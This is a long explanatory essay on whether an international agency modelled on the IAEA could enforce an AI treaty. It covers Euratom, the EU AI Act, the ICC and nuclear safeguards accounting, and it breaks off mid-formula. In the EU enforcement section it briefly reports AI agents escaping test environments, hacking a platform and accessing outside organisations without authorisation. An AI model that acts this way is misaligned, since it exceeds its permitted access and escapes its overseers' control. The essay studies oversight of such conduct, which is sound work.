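# Could an International Agency Enforce an AI Treaty Against All States and Companies? The IAEA as a Model

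## What enforcing a treaty involves, and what has been proposed for AI

Since 2023, politicians, company leaders and researchers have proposed an international agency that would make every state and company keep a treaty on artificial intelligence. They usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. No such AI treaty exists yet. The versions under discussion would govern how developers build, test and release the most capable AI systems (frontier models), on the grounds that a failure or misuse of one could do harm well outside the country it came from.

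People use the word "enforce" loosely. Someone who says that the IAEA enforces the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, in force since 1970) may mean that its inspectors count uranium, or that a state that cheats ends up under sanctions. Different institutions do those two things, so this section first defines its terms.

*Verification* means checking whether a party does what it has promised, and doesn't include responding to a violation. *Direct enforcement power* is the power to act against the violator itself without asking a state to do it, for example by entering a building, ordering work to stop, imposing a fine, seizing property or shutting down a facility. An *intergovernmental body* can act only through the agreement and means of its member states. A *supranational body* can make decisions that bind states or persons without each state's consent to each decision, as the European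 Commission does when it fines a company for joining a cartel.

An institution can have supranational authority without the power to enforce its decisions directly. The UN Security Council can adopt sanctions that bind every UN member, including the many with no seat on the Council. But it has no customs officers of its own, so it relies on national governments to freeze bank accounts and turn back ships, and they do not always do so.

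### Five steps, and a restaurant

Enforcement takes five steps. A city that wants clean restaurant kitchens goes through all of them:

1. **Authority over the actor.** The food law applies to anyone who sells meals in the city, whether the owner likes it or not.
2. **Detection.** An inspector turns up unannounced and puts a thermometer in the fridge.
3. **Finding of breach.** The health department decides that 12 °C breaks the rule and that the thermometer was working. The owner can dispute this.
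4. **Decision on a penalty.** The department sets a fine, or closes the place for two weeks.
5. **Carrying the penalty out.** Someone seals the door. If the owner breaks the seal, the police come.

Few people in a city think of these five steps as separate, because the same public authority backs them all. Between states, no single authority does. The world polices nuclear material roughly as a city would police restaurants if its food law bound only the owners who signed it and let them leave on three months' notice. The inspector would report to a committee of restaurant owners, and closing a restaurant would take a vote in which each of the five largest chains had a veto.

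The losses also multiply. If each of the five steps worked nine times in ten, given that the ones before it had worked, a violator would suffer the penalty only about six times in ten (0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59). If any step is missing, the violator escapes the penalty however well the other four work, as when inspectors document a violation but nobody acts on their findings.

### The IAEA, and what would take the place of uranium

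States founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to keep its assistance from being used for military purposes. The NPT later gave it the larger job of applying *safeguards*, a system of declarations, accounting, inspections and analysis meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which alone can impose binding UN sanctions.

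The IAEA has no police or army, and its inspectors cannot arrest anyone or confiscate plutonium. The Board can curtail or suspend the agency's own assistance to a violator. The General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, can also suspend a member's privileges and rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. These penalties are small for a government that has decided it wants a bomb. Of the five steps, the agency's staff do the detecting and its Board makes the finding. Authority comes from agreements that the inspected states sign, and any severe penalty has to come from outside the agency.

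Unlike the IAEA, an AI agency would monitor training compute, AI chips and model weights. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Drafters of AI treaties use it as a threshold to decide which models the rules cover. *AI chips* are the specialised processors that perform those operations, with many thousands working together in a data centre. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

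Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI because they are physical, expensive and must be manufactured. The analogy is weaker for model weights. An inspector can detect a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains, but a similar check would not detect stolen weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

### From OpenAI's blog post to a call by heads of government

The IAEA comparison became widely known through OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 22 May 2023 three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a short post that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than people. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could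 inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also restrict how widely developers deployed their models and dictate how securely they kept them.

The last two powers go beyond those of the IAEA, the model OpenAI named, which does not limit how many reactors a state may run. The proposed agency would therefore be closer to a licensing authority than an inspectorate. The proposal did not specify who would act against a developer or government that ignored a restriction.

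Three weeks later, on 12 June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He admired the IAEA for its expertise and its regulatory functions, though he conceded that those functions were limited. He added that only member states, not UN staff, could create such an agency. Member states did not create one in the next three years.

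On 21 September 2026, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a joint statement of under 300 words, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories say they are acting because AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating "an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states", which would convene states when AI models cross certain thresholds of capability.

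Measured against the five steps, the proposal is modest. The institution would set standards, which means writing the rule before enforcement begins. It would also "enable" verification, the second step, but this leaves open whether its own inspectors would do the checking. Convening states means that governments would meet. The signatories ask for no power to impose penalties or carry them out, and they ask UN members only to "explore" such an institution. They want the testing of models to be mandatory, but they address that request to the companies and name nobody who would compel a company that declined. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* accurately reports that the statement binds no one, founds no agency and sets no thresholds.

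Several news reports made the proposal sound tougher than it is. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, on cash.ch, told Swiss readers that the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks. According to a summary in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026), published by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, the institution would summon states that cross the agreed limits. In the original proposal, it is AI capabilities that cross a threshold, and no state is accused of anything.

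Some of the vagueness was deliberate. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb told Politico he would personally like a new IAEA-like body within the UN, but left the form open so that some governments' reservations about the UN would not derail the initiative. It also reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development. Støre also compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch. His post, which Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* reproduces, repeats the sentence about standards, verification and convening almost word for word and does not mention the IAEA.

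### Who signed

The Call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Some press reports put the number of countries at 21 or 22. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The others included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

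The missing countries mattered more than the number that took part. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as missing on the day after the launch. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that same week he wanted to broker his own global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

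Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, as The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports, but by late October the United States and China still had not. On 28 October Støre and Stubb hosted an online meeting to decide what to do next. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, and left it to experts from interested states to discuss possible international mechanisms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete suggestion, a pilot scheme in which countries would share reports of serious AI failures and near misses, much as aviation authorities do. The scheme is sensible and probably achievable, but it falls well short of an inspectorate.

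France, absent from the Call, published its own text on 9 November, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries (France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed it, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger and shut down systems that go wrong. Shutdown is a much stronger measure than anything in the Nordic text, but the companies themselves control it, and BetaKit notes that nobody has yet made clear how these commitments will be enforced.

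Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a global agreement is the wrong place to start. He told the agency behind the cash.ch report that governments have lost control of the companies, not of the technology. An agreement would take years to negotiate, he said, while the companies carried on as before. He argued that the EU and the United States could instead apply the laws they already have, and that the recklessness would soon stop if executives faced prison and their firms faced fines in the billions. Spielkamp has a point about the time a treaty would take, but his remedy depends on the governments that host the leading companies wanting to use it, and it would not restrain a government that develops AI itself. When NRK asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, what a call could change, he more or less conceded the point and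 said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic means they had.

### Three agencies under one name

Much of the disagreement over "an IAEA for AI" comes from people picturing different institutions. At least three are in play.

A **reporting agency** gathers information, sets standards and publishes its findings. Publicity is its only means of pressure. Wong's incident-reporting pilot would be a small first step toward such an agency, which could do most of what the Call's signatories describe. States risk fairly little by agreeing to one because it has so little power over them.

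A **trigger agency** also sets penalties in motion when it finds a breach, and states carry them out, for instance by cutting the violator off from AI chips. The IAEA is in this category, although a report from its Board does not oblige the Security Council to act. A treaty could make penalties automatic unless states voted to stop them. The convening power in the Call slightly resembles a trigger, but it would lead only to a meeting.

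An **enforcing agency** could enter a data centre, order a training run to stop and fine the company without waiting for the host government to act. OpenAI's leaders came close to proposing this in 2023 when they talked about restricting deployment. Opponents also tend to assume that this is what proposals for an AI agency mean. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) remarked that the Nordic proposal sounded something like the "globalist scheme of control" that Donald Trump had just told the UN he would oppose. The proposal's wording does not describe such a scheme.

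Whether an enforcement agency is realistic depends heavily on whom it would act against. International institutions already fine or inspect private companies, but no existing institution can do the same to a state with an army against that state's will.

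## Powers over companies and individuals

The IAEA has no authority over companies. A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons signs a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the agency, which places all the state's nuclear material under safeguards. The utility that runs a reactor is not a party to the agreement, but national law requires it to count its fuel and admit inspectors. The agreement also obliges the government to keep a national system for accounting for nuclear material. Operators report to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. If an operator falsifies its books, the IAEA can raise the matter with the government, but it cannot fine the operator or take away its licence.

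The IAEA's agreements make governments responsible for policing the companies on their territory. This has caused less trouble than it might have, because the nuclear violators that most worried other states, such as Iraq and North Korea, were governments. An AI treaty would have to deal with private companies, which build most of the leading models. A government might keep its promises while a company on its territory broke the rules. The treaty could leave governments to police these companies, as the IAEA's agreements do, or it could give the agency power over them directly.

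### Hamilton's case for laws that bind persons

The United States faced the same choice in its first decade. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could ask the states for soldiers and money but could not draft or tax anyone itself, and the states often ignored these requests. Alexander Hamilton explained why in *The Federalist 15* and *The Federalist 16*, two essays he published in December 1787 to argue for the new Constitution.

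Hamilton argued that a law without a penalty is only advice. Penalties can come from a court or an army, but a court can enforce them only against individuals, not states. He concluded that a union whose laws bind only its member governments can punish a breach only by going to war. Congress wasn't going to do that, so its resolutions were laws in theory but in practice "mere recommendations, which the States observe or disregard at their option".

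Hamilton then described two ways such a union can end. If it uses force against a large state, that state will find allies among its neighbours, foreign powers will gladly help, and the first war will probably break up the union. He thought it more likely that the union would end without a war, as the states that pay their share notice the ones that don't and stop paying too. Nobody can be sure who is at fault, because a state in arrears can always plead poverty. He also observed that earlier confederacies had rarely tried force except against their weaker members.

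His remedy was for the union to make laws for individuals and enforce them through courts. His strongest argument was that a reluctant state would then have to resist openly. A state can defeat a measure that needs its legislature to act by doing nothing, or by taking useless steps that look like compliance. But if a federal court orders a merchant to pay a duty, the state can stop it only by obstructing the court.

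The same applies to a treaty that caps training compute. If the treaty obliges governments to impose the cap, a reluctant government can delay the legislation for years and then understaff the regulator. If the agency can order the company directly to stop, that government has to obstruct the agency openly.

Hamilton thought the union's law would prevail over a defiant state only if the judges refused to join in the defiance and the people took the union's side. Even in a country with common courts and, as a last resort, a common army, that condition sometimes failed. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black pupils out of a Little Rock school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. When a judge ordered the Guard to stop, a mob took its place, and President Eisenhower sent in the 101st Airborne Division. The governor did have to defy the court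 openly, as Hamilton had predicted, but it still took federal troops to get the pupils into class, and an international agency would have no troops to send.

He also made the choice between courts and armies look starker than it is. In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary body for judges. Poland refused, and the European Commission collected the money without using force, by deducting it from EU funds due to Poland. This worked because the Commission already held something Poland wanted. An AI agency would have to arrange to hold something that states want.

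### Euratom's powers inside the plant

Europe applies Hamilton's remedy to nuclear material. Six states founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957, and every EU member now belongs to it. The European Commission runs Euratom's safeguards, which operate alongside the IAEA's. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) puts duties on "persons or undertakings" as well as on states. Anyone who operates a nuclear installation must describe its basic technical characteristics to the Commission and keep records of the material in it.

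Under Article 81, the Commission consults a government before an inspector's first assignment in its country, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. Inspectors may then go anywhere, see any data and question anyone whose work involves the material, at any hour, as far as safeguards require. The government may send officials along, but they may not slow the inspectors down.

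If someone refuses entry to Euratom inspectors, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities then have to get the inspectors in, because Euratom has no means of forcing entry itself.

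When a company breaks the safeguards rules, Article 83 gives the Commission four sanctions, in rising order of severity:

1. a warning;
2. withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
3. up to four months under the administration of a person or board whom the Commission and the host state choose together;
4. withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

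The list contains no fines. The top sanction is worse than a fine for most of the companies concerned, because a fuel plant cannot operate without uranium. The European Union treaty also makes an order to surrender material enforceable inside member states. These are direct enforcement powers, and the IAEA has none like them.

The Commission's powers have limits. An appeal suspends any of the four sanctions unless the Court orders otherwise. A government that doesn't want an administrator appointed can try to stall by rejecting every name. For breaches outside the safeguards chapter, Article 145 of the European Union treaty has the Commission call on the member state to punish the company, so the Commission, like the IAEA, must rely on the state to act. Article 84 exempts material that is in special processing for defence needs, or that a military establishment then holds under an operational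 plan. This exemption meant that France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, could join without opening its weapons programme to Commission inspectors.

### The pallet at Lingen

In 1990 the Commission put a company under administration over a mistake with nuclear material. On 8 May workers at Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel plant with about 200 employees in Lingen, in north-west Germany, opened two containers on a pallet to take out one box of uranium pellets. They then left the pallet outside, near the store for empty containers, with three full boxes still on it, and forgot about it.

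Three days later another employee was loading 72 empty containers for the parent company's plant in Richland, Washington. He saw labels on the forgotten containers warning of radioactive material, but he assumed from where they stood that they were empty and replaced the labels with ones marked "empty". The forgotten containers, which held low-enriched uranium and weighed about 147 kilograms in all, went by ordinary lorry to Luxembourg airport and by cargo plane to Seattle. Staff at Richland found them on 15 May during a routine radiation check. Nobody at Lingen had noticed that any uranium was missing until Richland got in touch.

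The company told the European Commission the next day. In *Commission Decision 90/413/Euratom* (1 August 1990), the Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert anything. The annual stock check had shown a discrepancy of only about 0.1 per cent. But the company had exported enriched uranium without giving notice or recording the export, and the Commission judged this too serious for a warning. It imposed the full four months of administration, limited to safeguards. Within that field, the administrators could see every document, enter every office and give managers and staff "any instructions whatsoever".

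The European Commission's *Commission Decision 90/465/Euratom* (1990) cites a letter of 15 August in which the German government agreed to the appointments. The administrators' term began on 21 August. In October the company asked the Court of Justice to annul both decisions. It argued that it had already tightened its own checks and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. Because the appeal suspended the sanction, the Commission had to ask the Court to enforce it at once.

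The Court of Justice did so on 7 December, in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), when the administrators had two weeks of their term left. The order was easy to make because the company agreed on the facts and did not object to the administrators finishing their work. The Court gave its final judgment on the company's challenge, in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), more than two years after the administrators' term had ended.

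The Lingen case proves that an international institution can install its own people inside a private company and have them give orders. But it was an easy case, because the company reported itself, the host government helped, and nobody lied. The sanction also did not help detect the uranium, which a radiation check in Washington State found without any inspector's involvement. The case does not show what would have happened if the company had hidden the export and the German government had backed the company.

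### The European Commission and AI companies

The Commission now has comparable powers over AI developers. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, binds companies without the need for national legislation. It covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for *general-purpose AI models*, the versatile models behind products such as ChatGPT. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems.

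All providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The duties began in August 2025. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and that full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027.

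Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can start by requiring a provider to hand over documents and any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the information isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, with the help of independent experts.

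The European Commission has set out how it will run evaluations and fine proceedings in a separate regulation, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation covers the technical access that providers must grant and their right to see the file and answer preliminary findings. The law firm CMS noted that the draft allowed the Commission to demand source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure on which a model runs. This is far more than any AI inspectorate has had before, but it is still access to a model on request, and the Commission has no equivalent here of the Euratom inspector's right to enter a plant at any time.

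After an evaluation, the Commission can order a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and can ultimately take the model off the EU market. It can also fine the provider. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) reports that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion would risk €600 million. Losing the European market is the greater threat, because a company that expected to earn several billion from a model might release it and pay the fine.

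The Commission collects a fine through the member states. Under the EU treaties, its decision is enforceable in each of them. Once a national authority has checked that the decision is authentic, the Commission can pursue the company's assets under local law. The decision has no such force outside the EU, and American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments. The Commission's power over an American developer therefore depends on what that developer owns and sells in Europe.

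### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August and describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

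The harder case arose that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

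News reports called this an investigation, which it is in the ordinary sense, but it is not yet a formal case. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not opened proceedings against either company or fined them.

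Before the EU can punish anyone, it will have to establish that it has authority over these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that the exemption covers what happened here, Constantin writes. Bloomberg's sources suggest the EU could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The dispute matters beyond these two companies because the EU's authority over foreign developers depends on their selling something in Europe, and an agent can break out of a laboratory before anything has been sold. A treaty meant to prevent accidents in training would have to cover work inside the laboratory as well as products on the market.

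The AI Office also has trouble checking what companies tell it. An open letter that Uuk summarises points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

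A company's home government can also put political pressure on a regulator over a fine that it has no legal power to block. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

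### A court with authority over presidents and no police

The threat of prison may deter a chief executive who would ignore a fine that shareholders will pay. Since 2002 the International Criminal Court in The Hague has been able to try and imprison individuals, including heads of state, for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its authority covers nationals of its member states and crimes on their territory, and the UN Security Council can refer other situations to it. The court has judges, prosecutors and a detention centre, but it relies on states to make arrests.

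By 2025 the Court's judges had made about sixty arrest warrants public. About twenty of the suspects had come into its custody, about thirty were still at large, and most of the rest had died.

Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, travelled abroad for years despite International Criminal Court warrants issued in 2009 and 2010. When he attended a summit in South Africa in 2015, a court in Pretoria ordered the government to keep him in the country while the judges considered whether he should be arrested. South Africa was a member of the International Criminal Court, its own law required the arrest, and its judges did what Hamilton would have hoped, but government officials still let his plane leave.

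The International Criminal Court has sought Vladimir Putin's arrest since March 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the Court, did not arrest him when he made a state visit in September 2024. The judges found Mongolia in breach and reported it to the assembly of member states, which cannot impose a serious penalty. Warrants still have some effect. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in Johannesburg, where South Africa would again have faced the embarrassment of hosting a leader wanted by the Court.

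The Philippines, by contrast, arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and flew him to The Hague the same day. The country had left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but the Court retained authority over crimes committed while the country was a member. By 2025 Duterte's family had fallen out with the government in power. The Court's arrest warrants thus work when the people who control the local police want them to. An AI agency that could indict executives but not arrest them would depend on local police in the same way, and most of the executives would live in countries that are proud of their companies and might be reluctant to arrest them.

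### What direct powers depend on

Euratom and the AI Act rest on law that binds companies in each member state as soon as it takes effect, but most treaties don't bind companies this way. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans on death row because officials had not told them of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that American courts could not enforce the ruling unless Congress legislated, and Texas executed one of the men that August. An AI agency's order to a Californian company could be unenforceable for the same reason. Congress could prevent this by passing a law that gives such orders effect, but it might choose not to, and a later Congress could repeal the law.

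National courts and officials also have to carry out the decisions, whether by giving a Euratom inspector access, seizing assets for an unpaid fine or handing over a suspect. This requires officials who will act against a local company or politician because an institution abroad has told them to, but it doesn't require a world police force. Officials in EU countries mostly do this, while the Court in The Hague has found officials willing to do it in only some countries.

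A company must also have something to lose if it breaks the rules. European fines work because few large developers want to give up the EU market, and a company that moves its headquarters elsewhere still has to comply if it wants European customers. A worldwide agency would have no market of its own to close. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests restricting access to advanced chips instead. Governments would refuse large concentrations of chips to companies that broke national rules, and an international agency would certify those rules. States without certification could not import the chips.

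That design leaves governments to regulate their companies, much as the IAEA does, but backs both levels of oversight with a penalty. Belfield argues that the AI chip supply chain suits this design. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, whereas the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 each. Belfield concedes that the design would matter much less if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers work without huge concentrations of chips.

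Trust is the hardest condition to reproduce. Germany agreed within two weeks to let administrators give orders inside a plant on its soil, but it already shared a court, a market and thirty years of cooperation with the institution that asked. It is difficult to imagine the United States or China doing the same for a leading AI laboratory at the request of an agency that employed the other's nationals. Even European states kept their military activities outside these powers. Euratom's safeguards exempt defence material, and the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a global treaty copied that exemption, a developer could try to avoid inspection by seeking a contract with its defence ministry.

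## How the IAEA checks what states declare

Penalties work only if someone detects the violation. Detecting violations is the main job of the IAEA's inspectors, who have been doing it for more than sixty years. Their method resembles a financial audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and the inspectors compare the declaration with what they can count, weigh and photograph. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines most of the terms below.

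### The declaration and the accounts behind it

A state that brings a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force sends the agency an opening inventory. The agreement also covers anything the state leaves off the list, so an omission is a violation. The state must describe each plant's layout, the material that flows through it and how the operator will measure that material. It must send the first details as soon as it decides to build a plant, and inspectors visit during construction to compare the building with the drawings.

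Full safeguards start when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to *enrich*, not when it is mined. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A state may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, which is a non-weapon military use, if it first agrees on the arrangements with the agency. Australia and Brazil have been negotiating such arrangements.

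The operator divides its plant into zones, called material balance areas, and measures everything that enters or leaves each one. It records every batch in a standard code, such as "BQ2F" for complete, fresh fuel assemblies of uranium dioxide. The national authority checks these accounts before sending them to the IAEA in Vienna.

A written declaration is useful even when it comes from the state under suspicion, because it commits the state to thousands of specific figures. A state that cheats has to keep the false figures consistent with the weighing records, the shipping papers and the reports of other countries that sent or received the material. The glossary lists ways a state might try to do this, such as overstating what it threw away, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

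### Material unaccounted for

About once a year the operator takes stock of everything in a zone. The accounts say how much should be there, and the difference between the two figures is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds 597 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

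The MUF should be zero where fuel comes as numbered assemblies, and any other result means a mistake or diversion. A plant that handles powder or liquid almost never gets exactly zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks inside the pipes. Inspectors there check whether the gap is bigger than measurement error can explain. The benchmark for a uranium fuel factory is a measurement error of 0.3 per cent. The discrepancy at Lingen, the German plant that sent uranium to Seattle by mistake, was about 0.1 per cent, so it would not have stood out.

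In a very large plant, normal measurement error can hide a large loss of material. The benchmark for measurement error in plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel is 1 per cent. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent error over a year's output would be around 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss would have to be about 260 kg, which is about 3.3 times that error and more than thirty times the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

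The agency therefore doesn't rely on an annual balance at such plants. Operators can supply figures in nearly real time, which lets inspectors calculate the balance far more often. At Rokkasho the agency also runs a laboratory jointly with Japan, so it doesn't have to send samples to Austria.

### How much material, and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing. Before the war of June 2025, Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

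Separate *timeliness goals* set how soon the agency should detect the loss of a significant quantity. They depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
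| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, quotes the principle that detection time should roughly match the time needed to make a weapon's parts. For the two most dangerous materials, these times are not closely matched. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have the parts ready before the next one. The agency may accept even longer intervals between inspections in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

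The quantities are also open to dispute. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kg, but the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for its own purposes. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for that. He therefore regards the figure as a political matter as much as a technical one. This seems right, because physics doesn't explain why the figure has stayed at 8 kg for more than forty years.

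### Seals, cameras and visits

Counting a store full of plutonium is slow, so inspectors try to avoid counting it twice. Once they have checked a container, they put a seal on it. The seal will show damage if somebody opens the container, though it can't keep anyone out. Cameras cover the doors, cranes and fuel ponds. If the seals and cameras are intact at the next visit, the old count still stands. The agency calls this *continuity of knowledge*. When the agency loses it, as it has in Iran, inspectors have to measure everything again and may never establish what happened in the meantime.

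The IAEA's inspection technology has improved considerably. Inspectors used to send metal seals to headquarters for examination, but they can check a newer type on site. Some storage facilities use a curtain of laser light to detect intrusions, so inspectors do not have to seal each cask separately. A partly autonomous robot can examine spent fuel under water by detecting the faint blue glow the fuel gives off. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency's surveillance, measurement and electronic sealing systems worked more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the year to June 2025. By then the agency had authorised image-recognition software to help review camera footage at seven Canadian facilities.

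On a routine inspection, inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, examine the seals, count items and measure some of them. They may take small samples for analysis at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or at one of 26 other laboratories in its network. They normally give one day to one week's notice, depending on the material, but make some visits without warning.

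IAEA inspectors are more restricted than the Euratom inspectors described in the previous section. A routine inspection covers only the *strategic points* that the agency and the state have agreed on, and a government may reject an inspector it dislikes.

### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they measure a random sample. For each item they compare the measured value with the declared one, and if the gap exceeds a set threshold they investigate, as *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* describes. To choose the size of the sample they use a short formula:

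n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

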